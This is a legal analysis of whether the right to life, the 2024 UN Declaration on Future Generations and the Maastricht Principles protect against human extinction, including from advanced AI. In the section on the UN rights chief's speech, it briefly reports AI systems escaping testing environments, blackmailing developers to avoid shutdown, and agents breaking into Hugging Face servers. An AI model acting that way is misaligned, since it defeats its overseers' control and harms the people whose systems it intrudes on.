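Precaution has no court of its own, so Druzin and colleagues connect it to the right to life, which has courts and monitoring bodies. If a government's own AI system killed people, the ban on arbitrary killing would apply directly, and the killing would have to be lawful, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Druzin and colleagues argue that no scientific, medical or military aim could make human extinction proportionate, which seems hard to dispute.

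But private companies develop much of the most powerful AI, and international human rights law does not bind companies directly. Under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not legally binding. The argument therefore depends on states' positive obligation to control what companies do. This is the most secure step, because the UN Human Rights Committee already expects states to protect life from private entities. The European Court of Human Rights has also held that states must protect people from natural disasters. It should therefore not matter whether the immediate cause of death is a company, a customer or a machine that nobody controls any more.

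In cases about dangerous activities, the European Court has said that states must regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must require everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect the people in danger. Applied to AI, this might mean a licence for training the most capable systems and inspectors with the power to stop a project, but Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others. Courts allow governments a "margin of appreciation", some freedom to choose their means. A court might find that a government which did nothing had violated the right to life, but it would be much less likely to order a particular safety test or a pause in development.

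### How likely must the danger be?

In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of particular people. The risk of extinction by AI would probably fail this test, because nobody can show that it is immediate. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on cases in which the state had to protect the public from a dangerous activity. In one of these, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul had buried nearby homes two years after experts warned the authorities.

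Cases like this are good precedents for requiring a state to act before anyone can tell when a disaster will come or whom it will kill. They help less when people dispute whether the danger exists. Everyone knew that methane could explode, but experts still disagree about whether an AI system could escape human control and kill everyone.

Some of the other precedents also support less than the argument needs. The UN Human Rights Committee told states to take account of the precautionary approach, but in a paragraph about the environment. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court relied on precaution in ruling against a state that had failed to assess an industrial risk, but the violation was of the right to private and family life, not the right to life. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia to show that a threat ten to fifteen years away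 can fall under Article 6, yet the Committee found no violation of that article. Their general point has some force, because courts have moved away from requiring an imminent death. Yuval Shany, the main drafter of the general comment, compared acting only at the last minute to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. Still, a judge would have to go further than the existing cases to apply them to extinction by AI.

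If, hypothetically, an agreed estimate gave AI a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in the next thirty years, every person alive would face a risk of death of roughly 1 in 3,000 each year. Few regulators would let a factory impose that risk on its neighbours, so each person would probably have a serious legal complaint on their own behalf. That complaint would not depend on adding up the risk across all 8.3 billion people.

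If the chance were one in ten million, the expected number of deaths would still be 830, but each person's own risk would be tiny, and a court would be unlikely to call it real. A government might reasonably give priority to dangers that threaten more people, but human rights law has no formula that makes a tiny risk a large violation when many people share it. The welfare conception has one, and its defenders may care a great deal about a chance of one in ten million if they also count future lives.

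### Causation, borders and courts

Developers in several countries might each cause a catastrophe, so a government could argue that its own failure to regulate made no difference. Under strict rules, the work might continue elsewhere. Druzin and colleagues themselves describe a race between American and Chinese companies. One reply is that due diligence is a duty to make an effort, which a state can neglect without causing any deaths. Another is that states have a duty to cooperate. When Ireland complained about a British plant for making nuclear fuel, the Law of the Sea Tribunal held in 2001 that prudence and caution required the two states to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them. A state that cannot remove the danger alone may therefore have to negotiate with others. This duty has some value, but a government could negotiate in good faith for years without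 reaching an agreement.

According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a state owes this duty to everyone in its territory, and to people abroad if its activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted a similar principle for environmental damage in 2017. Under the Committee's principle, anyone on Earth could have a claim against every country that hosts a dangerous AI project. Governments are likely to resist such a broad duty, and the United States has long denied that the Covenant protects people outside US territory.

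Druzin and colleagues see an important advantage of human rights law in the existing courts and committees that can hear complaints, and they see climate litigation as a model. But this advantage is smallest in the countries that matter most for AI, the United States and China. The companies they use as examples of the race (OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba) are all American or Chinese. The Human Rights Committee can consider complaints from individuals only if the state has accepted a separate protocol to the Covenant, which the United States has not done. China has not ratified the Covenant itself. The European and Inter-American human rights courts cannot hear a case against either country.

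Someone could more easily sue a European state for what it allows on its own territory, such as the use of American systems or the building of data centres. Such a lawsuit might influence companies that want European customers, but it would not stop them from training a dangerous system in another country. The legal duty may exist where no international court can enforce it, though national courts could in principle do so if their own law gives effect to the Covenant.

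### A remedy before the event

Human rights cases often begin after a death. Relatives complain, the state investigates, a court orders compensation, and the prospect of such cases makes other governments more careful. After extinction there would be no relatives, courts or governments. Druzin and colleagues accept that a duty to punish those responsible may seem "moot" if a superintelligent system ended humanity, but point out that states would still have to investigate and prosecute after smaller attacks. Those prosecutions could make developers more careful, but only if smaller disasters came before one that caused extinction, and Druzin and colleagues warn that humanity may have only one chance to get AI right.

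The law therefore has to apply while the danger is still only a risk. This is possible in principle, because the UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state can violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. The victims would be people alive now, and the wrong would be that their government had left them exposed. In practice, they would struggle to bring a case, because international human rights bodies usually require applicants to show that they are personally affected, and a danger to everyone does not single out any applicant.

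In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people who lived near a nuclear power station challenged the renewal of its licence. The European Court found that they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger to themselves. A person worried about AI would be unlikely to pass a test that a reactor's neighbours failed. Judges could relax the test because the possible harm is so large, and they would have a strong reason to do so because nobody could bring a case after human extinction. They would then have to explain why the same reasoning did not open the courts to complaints about every remote global danger.

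### The UN rights chief's warning

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026 that he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI systems could pose "an existential risk to humanity", as quoted in CNA's *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. He called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety and security before it was too late. AI was one of several topics in the speech, which began with "an age of extremes" marked by wars and polarisation, according to the transcript published by the UN's Geneva office (UNOG, *HRC63*, 2026).

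Türk wanted countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also asked for independent verification and closer industry cooperation on security, and promised to write to AI companies in the following days to urge them to reduce the risks. He considered an AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. CNA wrote that he was apparently referring to the disclosure in July that OpenAI's agents had escaped supposedly controlled environments and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software.

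The High Commissioner's speech cannot create legal duties, but it could help a claimant prove that the danger was foreseeable, since a government can no longer say that nobody in authority had raised it. The July incident would help more, because it is evidence that an AI system can go beyond the limits its developers set, though not that such a system could kill everyone.

It is also unclear whether Türk meant extinction in particular. According to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026), his office described the risks as including disruption to services, communications and democratic systems. These would seriously harm living people, and some could be existential in the wider sense if they permanently damaged democracy, but they fall far short of human extinction.

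In the same speech, Türk raised an AI problem that fits the right to life much more easily. He said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the previous month, and called for an urgent ban on weapons that take lives without human involvement (Kumari, *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity*). The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment had already opposed developing or using autonomous weapons unless it is established that their use conforms with Article 6. A lawyer who wanted to use the right to life against AI would probably start with a case like this, which has three identifiable victims and a state that allegedly killed them.

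### Why the later lives add nothing

Despite these difficulties, a lawyer could call extinction by catastrophe the largest possible violation of the right to life. It would kill every holder of the right, and a state that could have foreseen and reduced the danger would have failed all of them. This argument does not extend to the lives that never began, because Article 6 protects people from losing their lives, and someone who was never born has not lost one. The state's duties are also limited to people in its territory or under its jurisdiction, which excludes people who never exist.

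The UN Human Rights Committee warns that environmental degradation and climate change could stop "present and future generations" from enjoying the right to life. The measures that follow concern pollution, natural resources and emergencies, and they make most sense as protection for people who will be born and could then die early. One could also read the warning to mean that extinction would take the right away from future generations by preventing them from existing. That reading would have strange results, since any policy that reduced the number of births would also reduce the number of people who could enjoy the right.

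Under Article 6, the only difference between Parfit's two wars is therefore the 83 million extra deaths in the war that kills everyone. Each of these deaths is as grave a violation as any other, but no graver for being among the last. The precautionary principle does not change this, because it applies to damage that is serious or irreversible, and either war would trigger it. The permanence of extinction is a reason to act early, but it does not increase the number of victims.

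If everyone freely chose to have no children, humanity would die out without anyone's right to life being violated. Human rights law would also restrict some attempts to prevent this. The UN Human Rights Committee says states should ensure access to a wide range of affordable contraceptives and may not regulate abortion in ways that force women and girls to resort to unsafe procedures. A government that banned contraception to save the species would be acting against the rights of living people, and it could not justify the ban by citing the right to life of children not yet conceived.

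## The 2024 UN Declaration on Future Generations

Human rights law protects people who exist, so the obvious place to look for an international promise to later generations is the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). World leaders adopted it at the Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024. It is annexed to a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future, and consists of a preamble, ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions.

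In 1997, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations. Its wording on human survival was stronger than anything states accepted in 2024. Daniella Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, is therefore slightly generous in describing the 2024 declaration as the first intergovernmental agreement to formally enshrine the interests of people not yet born (Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*).

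### What states promised, and to whom

The preamble defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". This definition excludes young people alive today, whom politicians often group with the unborn. It also presupposes that later generations will exist.

The Declaration's standard phrase for what states should protect is the "needs and interests" of future generations, which it uses eleven times. The phrase is convenient because it covers whoever is born. People in 2300 will need water whichever policies we choose, so a government can plan for their needs without solving the non-identity problem. But it is hard to see how coming into existence could itself be a need, since there is nobody to lack it beforehand.

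The declaration's promises cover peace, poverty, gender equality, climate change, migration, schools, health, physical education and the return of cultural property to its countries of origin. None of them mentions extinction, existential risk, nuclear weapons or artificial intelligence. The pledge on technology is to "harness the benefits" of existing, new and emerging technologies and "mitigate the associated risks" through governance at all levels, and most of it concerns digital divides and the transfer of technology to poorer countries. This pledge covers AI along with every other technology, but does not specify which risks states meant.

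In the Declaration, states promise to cooperate in responding to "demographic trends and realities", including rapid population growth, declining birth rates and ageing populations. They treat all three as matters of population and development policy. A fall in births that never reversed would end humanity without killing anyone, but the commitment expresses no concern for the continuation of the species. It does not suggest that too few births would be worse than too many, or that the promises would lose their point if the population fell below a certain size.

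### The warning in the Pact

*The Pact for the Future* (2024) opens in much more alarming terms. Leaders state in the first paragraph that the agreement is meant to protect the needs and interests of present and future generations, and in the second that they are "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". They do not define existential risk, and the outcome they fear is "a future of persistent crisis and breakdown", in which people would still exist.

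In the chapter on peace and security, leaders warn that a nuclear war "could pose an existential threat to humanity" and recommit to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. They also promise to prepare better for natural, accidental and deliberate releases of biological agents. They agree to keep assessing the risks of military uses of AI and to urgently advance discussions about lethal autonomous weapons. The chapter covers several of the most plausible causes of human extinction, but it treats them as threats to international peace and security, so it focuses mainly on the people whom a war or an outbreak would kill.

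The Declaration may omit existential risks because states divided the subjects among the documents. Weapons went into the Pact and digital technology into its other annex, the Global Digital Compact, which left the Declaration to deal with planning for later generations. That would be a sensible way to avoid repetition, but it means that states mention existential risks in one document and define the people whom extinction would prevent from being born in another, without connecting the two.

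### How the wording changed

The Dutch and Jamaican diplomats leading the negotiations produced a *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* in March 2024. Three revisions followed before the summit: *REV1* in late May, then *REV2* and *REV3*. The table compares the wording on the points most relevant here.

| Subject | Zero draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
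| Prosperity of future generations | Their "rights" to thrive | Their "ability" to thrive | Their "opportunity" to thrive | As revision 2 | As revision 2 |
| Health | Their "rights" to the highest standard | They will enjoy the "same right" | "The right of future generations" | A right with no named holder | As revision 3 |
| Technology | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | Adds "ethical" | As revision 1, marked "placeholder" | "Responsible and ethical use" | As revision 3 |
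| Nuclear weapons | Absent | Absent | Absent | "A safer world without nuclear weapons" | Absent |
| Declining birth rates | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Existential risk | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Special envoy | "Encourage" | "Encourage" | "Request" | "Take note" | "Take note" |

The clearest trend across the drafts is the weakening of language on rights. Under the zero draft, states would have guaranteed the rights of future generations to prosperity and health, and worked with others to "respect, protect and fulfill" their "needs, interests and rights". The first revision dropped "rights" from that phrase. The right to health lasted longer, but by the third revision the text no longer attributed it to future generations, and states instead promised to protect it and to promote well-being "for present and future generations". The second revision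 also replaced "our obligations to future generations" with "our pledge".

Another deletion received less attention but may matter as much to lawyers. The zero draft's preamble warned that today's challenges, if left unaddressed, "will compound harm to future generations", and acknowledged that they "are now more foreseeable than in the past". The first revision dropped both passages, and no later version mentions harm to future generations. Under the right to life, a state's duty to act depends on whether it could foresee a threat, so a government worried about lawsuits would have had a reason to object to the second phrase, though this is only a guess about motives.

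The retreat from rights mattered less for human extinction than for the living conditions of future people. In the zero draft, the rights belonged to generations who "are yet to come" and would "eventually inherit this planet". That wording would have strengthened the claims of people who will live in a poorer world, but people who would never live because of a catastrophe would still have had no claim, since the rights were to thrive and be healthy once alive.

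The clause on nuclear weapons came closest to expressing concern about human survival. It appeared only in the third revision, in a new pledge on peace and security, and the final text keeps the pledge but not the clause. Nuclear-armed states had an obvious interest in removing it, and some of them had objected when the UN Human Rights Committee condemned these weapons under the right to life. But diplomats may also have thought the clause unnecessary, because leaders recommitted in the Pact itself to eliminating nuclear weapons, in firmer terms than "seeking a safer world". The deletion is therefore weak evidence that states cared less about the danger.

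The wording on technology became vaguer during drafting. The early drafts called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" technology and linked the pledge to the Pact and the Global Digital Compact. The third revision dropped the reference to safety and the link, and put more emphasis on equity and the divides between countries. Readers of the final text must infer that the risks of emerging technologies might include risks to everyone's life.

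### What advocates wanted

The idea of a declaration came from *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, which also called for an effort to define and identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks". *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023) proposed a short document with four themes: a sustainable planet, emerging technology, existential risks and long-term development. The paper's four authors included Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk.

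Hale and colleagues chose these themes by asking which present choices last far into the future, have important effects there and are under our collective control. Existential risks were the clearest case. They wanted the definition to include unlikely risks, for the same reason people wear a seat belt on a journey that will almost certainly end safely. They named nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pathogens and AI systems that are not aligned with human values, and they wanted provision for dangers nobody has yet identified.

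Hale and colleagues argued for involving the UN partly on economic grounds. If one country spends money on preventing a global catastrophe, every other country benefits, so each government has a reason to spend too little and leave the cost to others. This argument works even if one counts only the people alive now, and on that basis they thought present spending was far too low. They added that the benefits also go to all later generations, who have no say in the decision.

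The statement that future generations cannot stand up for "their own right to life" overstates the law, since people who never exist have no such legal right. The argument does not depend on that right, however, because a government can have a duty to prevent extinction without owing it to the people who would have been born.

They described future generations as people who do not yet live "but will", which is very close to the wording that states later adopted. But they also wrote that the declaration "should not assume that future generations have the opportunity to live and thrive", and should instead acknowledge a responsibility to ensure that they do. The word "will" in the final definition is therefore harmless in itself, but a commitment to make it true is missing.

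Existential risk is the only one of the four themes that states left out entirely. Hale and colleagues had also warned negotiators against "a long list of parochial interests and pet issues", but the warning seems to have had little effect on the final list of commitments.

Other campaigners cared more about institutions than wording. The World Federalist Movement (WFM-IGP), which promotes stronger global governance, lobbied governments for a UN representative of future generations and takes some credit for the Declaration's mention of one (WFM-IGP's *One Big Step Closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations*).

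It is harder to say who resisted, because the successive drafts show where states disagreed but not which governments asked for which changes. According to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024), states contested every sentence for months. Javier Surasky's analysis of the first revision, *Declaration on Future Generations, Rev. 1* (2024), reported that people were calling the summit negotiations the least participatory and transparent of any UN conference in 30 years.

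Surasky objected that the draft mostly repeated existing promises. He thought it avoided the difficult questions, such as how to divide benefits and burdens between generations and how to act without knowing what later people will want. He also complained that it never mentioned intergenerational justice. The next revision added "justice and equity" to the preamble, but only in an observation about what many national legal systems, cultures and religions seek to promote.

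### Legal force

The Declaration is part of a General Assembly resolution, which on a subject like this does not bind states as a treaty would. Nobody can take a government to court for breaking it. Hale and colleagues had predicted that a declaration would create no new substantive legal obligations, but they hoped that judges and drafters of treaties and constitutions would use it as a reference point.

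That hope is realistic, since the Rio Declaration of 1992 was not binding either, yet courts and governments have relied on its precautionary principle ever since. But judges can use only what the 2024 Declaration says, and neither its preamble nor its commitments give much direct support to the argument that governments must keep humanity in existence. The Maastricht Principles are a better source for the argument that future people have rights. As Eco-Business's *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* explains, this 2023 text by experts and civil society groups recognises future generations as holders of human rights.

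Governments also protected their freedom to decide how to carry out the promises. They accept the main responsibility for doing so "in line with their respective constitutional frameworks", and the UN will support them "upon their request". Both qualifications first appeared in the second revision.

The firmest decisions concern the UN's own work. The General Assembly will hold a high-level meeting on future generations during its eighty-third session, which begins in September 2028, and the Secretary-General must present a report to the meeting. Heads of state will also review the Pact at the beginning of that session. Earlier drafts had included an annual forum, an annual report and a permanent place on the Assembly's agenda.

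### The envoy and the follow-up

The most visible proposal was a Special Envoy for Future Generations, who would advocate long-term thinking across the UN system and help states carry out the Declaration. States agreed to "take note" of this proposal, which in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Guterres was free to go ahead anyway, and in October 2024 Guy Ryder, a senior UN official, announced that Guterres intended to appoint an envoy within weeks. Supporters at the United Nations University were pleasantly surprised, because many had assumed during the negotiations that the idea was dead.

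A lack of money has held up the envoy's appointment. In December 2024, states approved only $2.9 million of the $8.5 million that Guterres had requested to begin carrying out the Pact, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. In June 2025, the committee where states negotiate the UN budget rejected a new post for the envoy, and the proposed budget for 2026 no longer included one. By then the UN had begun a reform programme, UN80, after the United States withdrew funding. The UN's progress page on *Paragraph 32(a)* of the Declaration lists the terms of reference as complete but the appointment as "temporarily on hold". Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

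In the United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*, Adam Day called the rejection a mistake. He argued that cuts that save money now may cost far more later, and that an envoy could help states decide which of the UN's thousands of tasks to keep. The argument is reasonable, but it asks governments to fund an envoy whose job would be to warn them about short-sighted cuts.

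Other work has continued with less publicity. Jamaica and the Netherlands have formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations, a coalition of states that presses for the Declaration's implementation. The Secretary-General's office is setting up a network of officials across UN bodies and was still working towards its June 2026 deadline when it last updated its page on *Paragraph 31*. The office was also due to start collecting material for the 2028 report by the end of March 2026, but its page on *Paragraph 32(c)* lists this step as not started. In July 2026, the president of the General Assembly held an informal meeting to take stock of the Pact, and Tilbury reports that the meeting reaffirmed the plan for a review in 2028.

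In March 2026, the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, which it presented as its contribution to the Pact for the Future. The strategy covers how the EU makes policy, access to education, housing and health care, and differences between regions. The Commission also promises an index of fairness between generations. A progress report is due in early 2028, in time for the UN's review.

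The General Assembly returned to the subject in June 2026, when it proclaimed 2027 to 2036 an International Decade of Strengthening of Peace for Future Generations. Xinhua's *UNGA proclaims 2027-2036 as Int'l Decade of Strengthening of Peace* (2026) reports a vote of 153 to 1 with no abstentions. The resolution repeats the phrase "needs and interests", and its activities depend on voluntary contributions. States seem willing to endorse the language again as long as they don't have to pay for it.

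### Does it protect the continuation of humanity?

A lawyer could argue that the Declaration implicitly commits states not to prevent future generations from existing, because states promise in it to give those generations the "opportunity" to thrive, and nobody can thrive without existing. The lawyer could also cite the Pact for the Future, to which the Declaration is annexed. Lawyers read a treaty's annexes together with its main text, and it seems natural to do the same here. The Pact's main text opens with a promise to protect future generations, followed immediately by a warning about existential risks. It also recalls the UN Charter's promise to protect "succeeding generations" from war, which would mean little if a war that caused human extinction could be lawful.

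The opposing argument is that the promises are conditional. A couple who promise their future children a good education do not break that promise by having no children. Similarly, states have promised that whoever comes after us will inherit a decent world, and they can mean this seriously without promising that anyone will come. The phrase "who will inherit this planet" does not change this, because it appears in a statement of what states are "cognizant" of. States treated the existence of later generations as a known fact, and people do not usually promise to bring about something they already take as fact.

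The 1997 UNESCO declaration strengthens this second argument. According to its third article, present generations should strive to ensure "the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". Its preamble warns that the existence of humankind is under threat, and another article opposes scientific and technological progress that compromises the preservation of the human species. Diplomats in 2024 therefore had both clear wording on survival from another UN body and a detailed proposal from Hale and colleagues, but used neither. They may have felt that the Pact already dealt with the danger. Even so, it is difficult to read a commitment to human survival into the 2024 Declaration when its drafters could easily have included one.

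The conditional reading therefore seems better, although it gives the same odd result for Parfit's two wars as the threshold notion of harm, because only the war with survivors leaves descendants whom states could fail. States that killed everyone would still have broken their promises on peace and human rights to the people they killed, but on this reading the loss of later lives would not be a further breach of the Declaration.

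Government action since 2024 also fits the conditional reading. The EU strategy addresses how to share opportunities between age groups and generations that will exist. The School of International Futures' *One Year in Practice* cites the Dutch "Generation Test" as an example of the Declaration's principles at work. The test is meant to apply fairness between generations consistently across policymaking. Both fall under the justice conception of harm, and a government could carry out both well while ignoring the risk of extinction.

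The next Secretary-General could use the report for the 2028 meeting to address human extinction. States have promised to invest in preparing for "future global shocks", and nothing prevents the report from including shocks that nobody would survive. An envoy could make the same case without any new text, but would soon have to take positions on nuclear arsenals and advanced AI. The governments that control the UN's budget may prefer an envoy to focus on pensions and sea levels.

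## The Maastricht Principles, climate rulings and the rights of future people

In the 2024 Declaration, states promised to protect the needs and interests of future generations but did not give them rights. A group of human rights experts had already gone further on 3 February 2023, when they adopted the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* in the Dutch city of Maastricht, which Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023) drafted. Under these 36 principles, people who will be born in 2150 are already entitled to all human rights, and a government that endangers those rights violates them today. This is probably the strongest claim that prominent lawyers have made on behalf of future people.

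Sandra Liebenberg, a South African law professor, chaired the seven-member group that drafted the Maastricht Principles, and the process took nearly six years. The 58 people who endorsed the Principles, all in a personal capacity, include Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and several members of the committees that monitor UN human rights treaties. Maastricht University describes the Principles as an expert opinion, so they are not legally binding.

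In November 2023, less than a year after the Maastricht Principles were adopted, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights cited them in a ruling for residents of La Oroya, a Peruvian town that a metal smelter had polluted for decades. The Court cited them to support its view that the rights of future generations oblige states to guarantee children's rights and not to endanger those rights in the future. The children in question were already alive, so the judges were using the rights of future people to support a duty towards living children.

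### Rights without a time limit

The Maastricht Principles define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist" and will inherit the Earth. The definition excludes living children, though Liebenberg and colleagues want governments to give children's views special weight because children are closest in time to people not yet born.

The main legal argument for the rights of future people is that no human rights instrument limits rights to the present time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the two UN Covenants of 1966 recognise the equal rights of "all members of the human family". If that family includes people who will join it later, they have these rights too.

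Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025) defend this reading in their *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*. Under international law, lawyers interpret a treaty by considering the ordinary meaning of its words, their context and the treaty's purpose, and they may also consider its drafting history and what states did afterwards. Basson and colleagues find support in all of these. The drafters of the Universal Declaration wanted to ensure that "future generations would enjoy" human rights. In 2022 the UN General Assembly linked environmental protection to the enjoyment of human rights "for present and future generations". Many treaties on the environment and cultural heritage also mention future generations.

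The treaties' silence is weak evidence, however, because they do not exclude the dead either. Principle 5 includes human beings of the past among those entitled to the full enjoyment of human rights, which is hard to understand as a legal entitlement. The treaties are also not entirely silent. Under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state owes its duties to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and people who do not exist are not within any territory. The drafters of the Universal Declaration may only have hoped that later people would have the same rights once they were born. Later practice supports the argument only if it shows that the parties agree on what a treaty means, and in 2024 states removed the rights of future generations from a non-binding text.

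A more modest claim would be easier to defend. A child born in 2150 will have rights then, and a government that buries leaking drums of waste in 2026 can violate them then, even if nobody holds rights before birth. The Maastricht Principles add that the child's rights count now, so a representative could go to court in 2026 instead of leaving the child to sue a government that may no longer exist. This is a good reason for lawmakers to adopt the Principles, but it does not show that the law already contains them. The introduction to the Principles blurs this difference by presenting the text as both a clarification and a progressive development of existing law.

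### Unknown people and different people

Basson and colleagues deal with the non-identity problem briefly. They write that our inability to identify the particular people who will be alive in the future does not rule out duties towards them, and a footnote refers to Parfit. But Parfit's problem arises because our choices affect who is born, not because we don't know who will be. If someone buries a bomb in a park with a timer set for a hundred years, we don't know whom it will kill, but the victims would have gone on living without it, whereas Marta would never have been born without the policy that made her poor.

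Basson and colleagues, following the Maastricht law professor Fons Coomans and his co-authors, make a second argument that comes closer to answering Parfit. They argue that one can specify a class of future people, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180, and that people now owe this class a duty if it will foreseeably be denied fundamental rights unless they refrain from certain conduct. Parfit rejected this kind of reply because "the residents of Mumbai" would be different people under different policies.

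The argument still works well enough as a rule for governments, because an official deciding on a sea wall only needs to know that someone will live behind it. It is harder to say what a particular resident can complain about, but it helps that the duty concerns fundamental rights. A resident without safe water falls below a minimum standard whatever the alternative was, so the duty relies on a threshold notion of harm.

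Principle 6 also protects future people who are above the minimum, by prohibiting discrimination between generations. Such discrimination includes wasting essential resources, leaving later people to deal with present crises, and valuing future lives less than present ones. Marta's community would therefore have violated her rights even if she had enough to eat. Many economists would also violate this principle, because they discount future costs. At 3 percent a year, a harm a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of the same harm today. The prohibition expresses the justice conception as a right, and it has the same difficulty with Marta's case.

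### Precaution, dangerous technologies and victims

Under Principle 9, states must act when there are reasonable grounds for concern that conduct may violate the rights of future generations. They must take an especially strong precautionary approach to threats of "irreparable harm to the Earth's ability to sustain human life". Those who want to engage in the conduct always bear the burden of proof, which becomes heavier as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse. Conduct that might cause human extinction would presumably carry the heaviest burden.

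Basson and colleagues add that no cost analysis can override precaution where human rights are under threat, and they apply the precautionary principle well beyond the environment. They are too confident in describing the shift in the burden of proof as an established understanding. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in 2010, and one of their sources, the Wingspread Statement of 1998, is a declaration by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists.

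The Principles are much more specific about dangerous technologies than the 2024 Declaration. Among the violations are developing or using:

- AI systems that threaten the full enjoyment of the human rights of future generations
- weapons of mass destruction, without any of the qualifications that the UN Human Rights Committee added in its own condemnation

States also commit a violation if they fail to protect future generations from biological threats, or to regulate, and where appropriate prohibit, research that poses a substantial and foreseeable risk. The examples given are genetic engineering and geo-engineering (deliberately altering the climate). Another principle requires governments to control companies.

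This list covers most of the ways people might cause their own extinction, but the word "extinction" never appears in the Principles. The clause on AI refers to the "full enjoyment" of rights, which fits surveillance or unfair automated decisions better than extinction. The closest clause concerns the Earth's ability to sustain human life. It would cover a ruined climate, but not a disease that killed every human and left the Earth habitable.

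Principle 29 defines victims as future persons, groups and peoples who face a substantial and foreseeable risk of suffering violations. A state becomes responsible when it fails in its duty, even if no injury has yet occurred. States must give victims' representatives access to the courts, and future generations are to be represented in politics through ombudspersons, guardians or reserved seats in parliament. Nobody can ask future people whether these representatives speak for them. John Bliss, an American law professor, interviewed 53 people for *Existential Advocacy* (2024), his study of lawyers and other advocates who work to prevent existential catastrophes. One interviewee told him that future generations "don't get to chime in".

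### What the courts have done in climate cases

Judges have had to think harder about future people in climate cases than in any other kind. The commentary by Basson and colleagues considers nothing after September 2024, so it covers only the first two rulings in this table.

| Ruling | Who went to court | Whom the judges admitted | Position of future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Federal Constitutional Court, March 2021 | Mostly young people, and two environmental associations | The individuals, on the basis of their own rights | The state may have a duty to protect them, but they hold no rights |
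| European Court of Human Rights, *KlimaSeniorinnen*, April 2024 | An association of older Swiss women, and four women individually | The association | The burden on them helps to explain the duties owed to the living |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights, advisory opinion, 2025 | Chile and Colombia asked for the opinion | Nobody needed standing | They share a collective interest that a right protects |
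| International Court of Justice, advisory opinion, July 2025 | The UN General Assembly asked for the opinion | Nobody needed standing | Their interests guide the interpretation of states' duties |

The German case concerned a 2019 law that limited greenhouse gas emissions only until 2030. Official advisers had estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, and the law would have allowed most of that to be used up by 2030. The judges reasoned that young people would then have to accept drastic cuts affecting almost everything they do. The law therefore already endangered their freedom, and parliament had to set targets for the years after 2030. This argument depended on the complainants being alive to experience the cuts. The judges stated that neither unborn people nor future generations as a whole have fundamental rights, but accepted that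 the state could have an "objective" duty to protect future generations, which no individual can claim.

Basson and colleagues cite this decision as part of a trend towards allowing young people to sue on behalf of themselves and future generations, but it shows only that they can sue on behalf of themselves. The Colombian Supreme Court's 2018 decision, in a case that 25 young people brought over deforestation in the Amazon, is a better example, though courts have rarely gone as far.

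In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about the warming that exposed them to deadly heatwaves. The European Court of Human Rights held that to bring such a case, an individual must face particularly intense effects and have a pressing need for protection, which none of the four women did. It allowed their association to bring the case, partly because associations may be the only way for people with little influence to be heard, and partly because later generations will bear much of the burden. It found a violation of the right to private and family life and did not decide whether the right to life applied. The judges said that a state's obligations extend to individuals who are alive and within its jurisdiction, so the burden on future people supported the association's standing but did not make them rights-holders.

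Of the four courts, the Inter-American Court came closest to the Maastricht position. In an advisory opinion published in July 2025, it recognised a right to a healthy climate. It said that the collective dimension of this right protects the interest of present and future generations, and of other species, in a climate fit to live in. Sharing in a collective interest is still less than having an individual right to life. The court also urged states to allow broad access to their courts for collective claims.

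The International Court of Justice was more cautious, although the General Assembly had asked it directly about obligations towards "present and future generations". The judges unanimously found that states have binding duties to protect the climate, and called the subject "an existential problem of planetary proportions". They treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing duties. According to the University of Auckland's *Due Regard for Future Generations*, the law professor Caroline Foster had asked beforehand whether international law contains an unrecognised requirement of due regard for future generations. The Court told states to take account of "due regard for the interests of future generations" when they carry out their obligations, but it created no separate duty or corresponding right.

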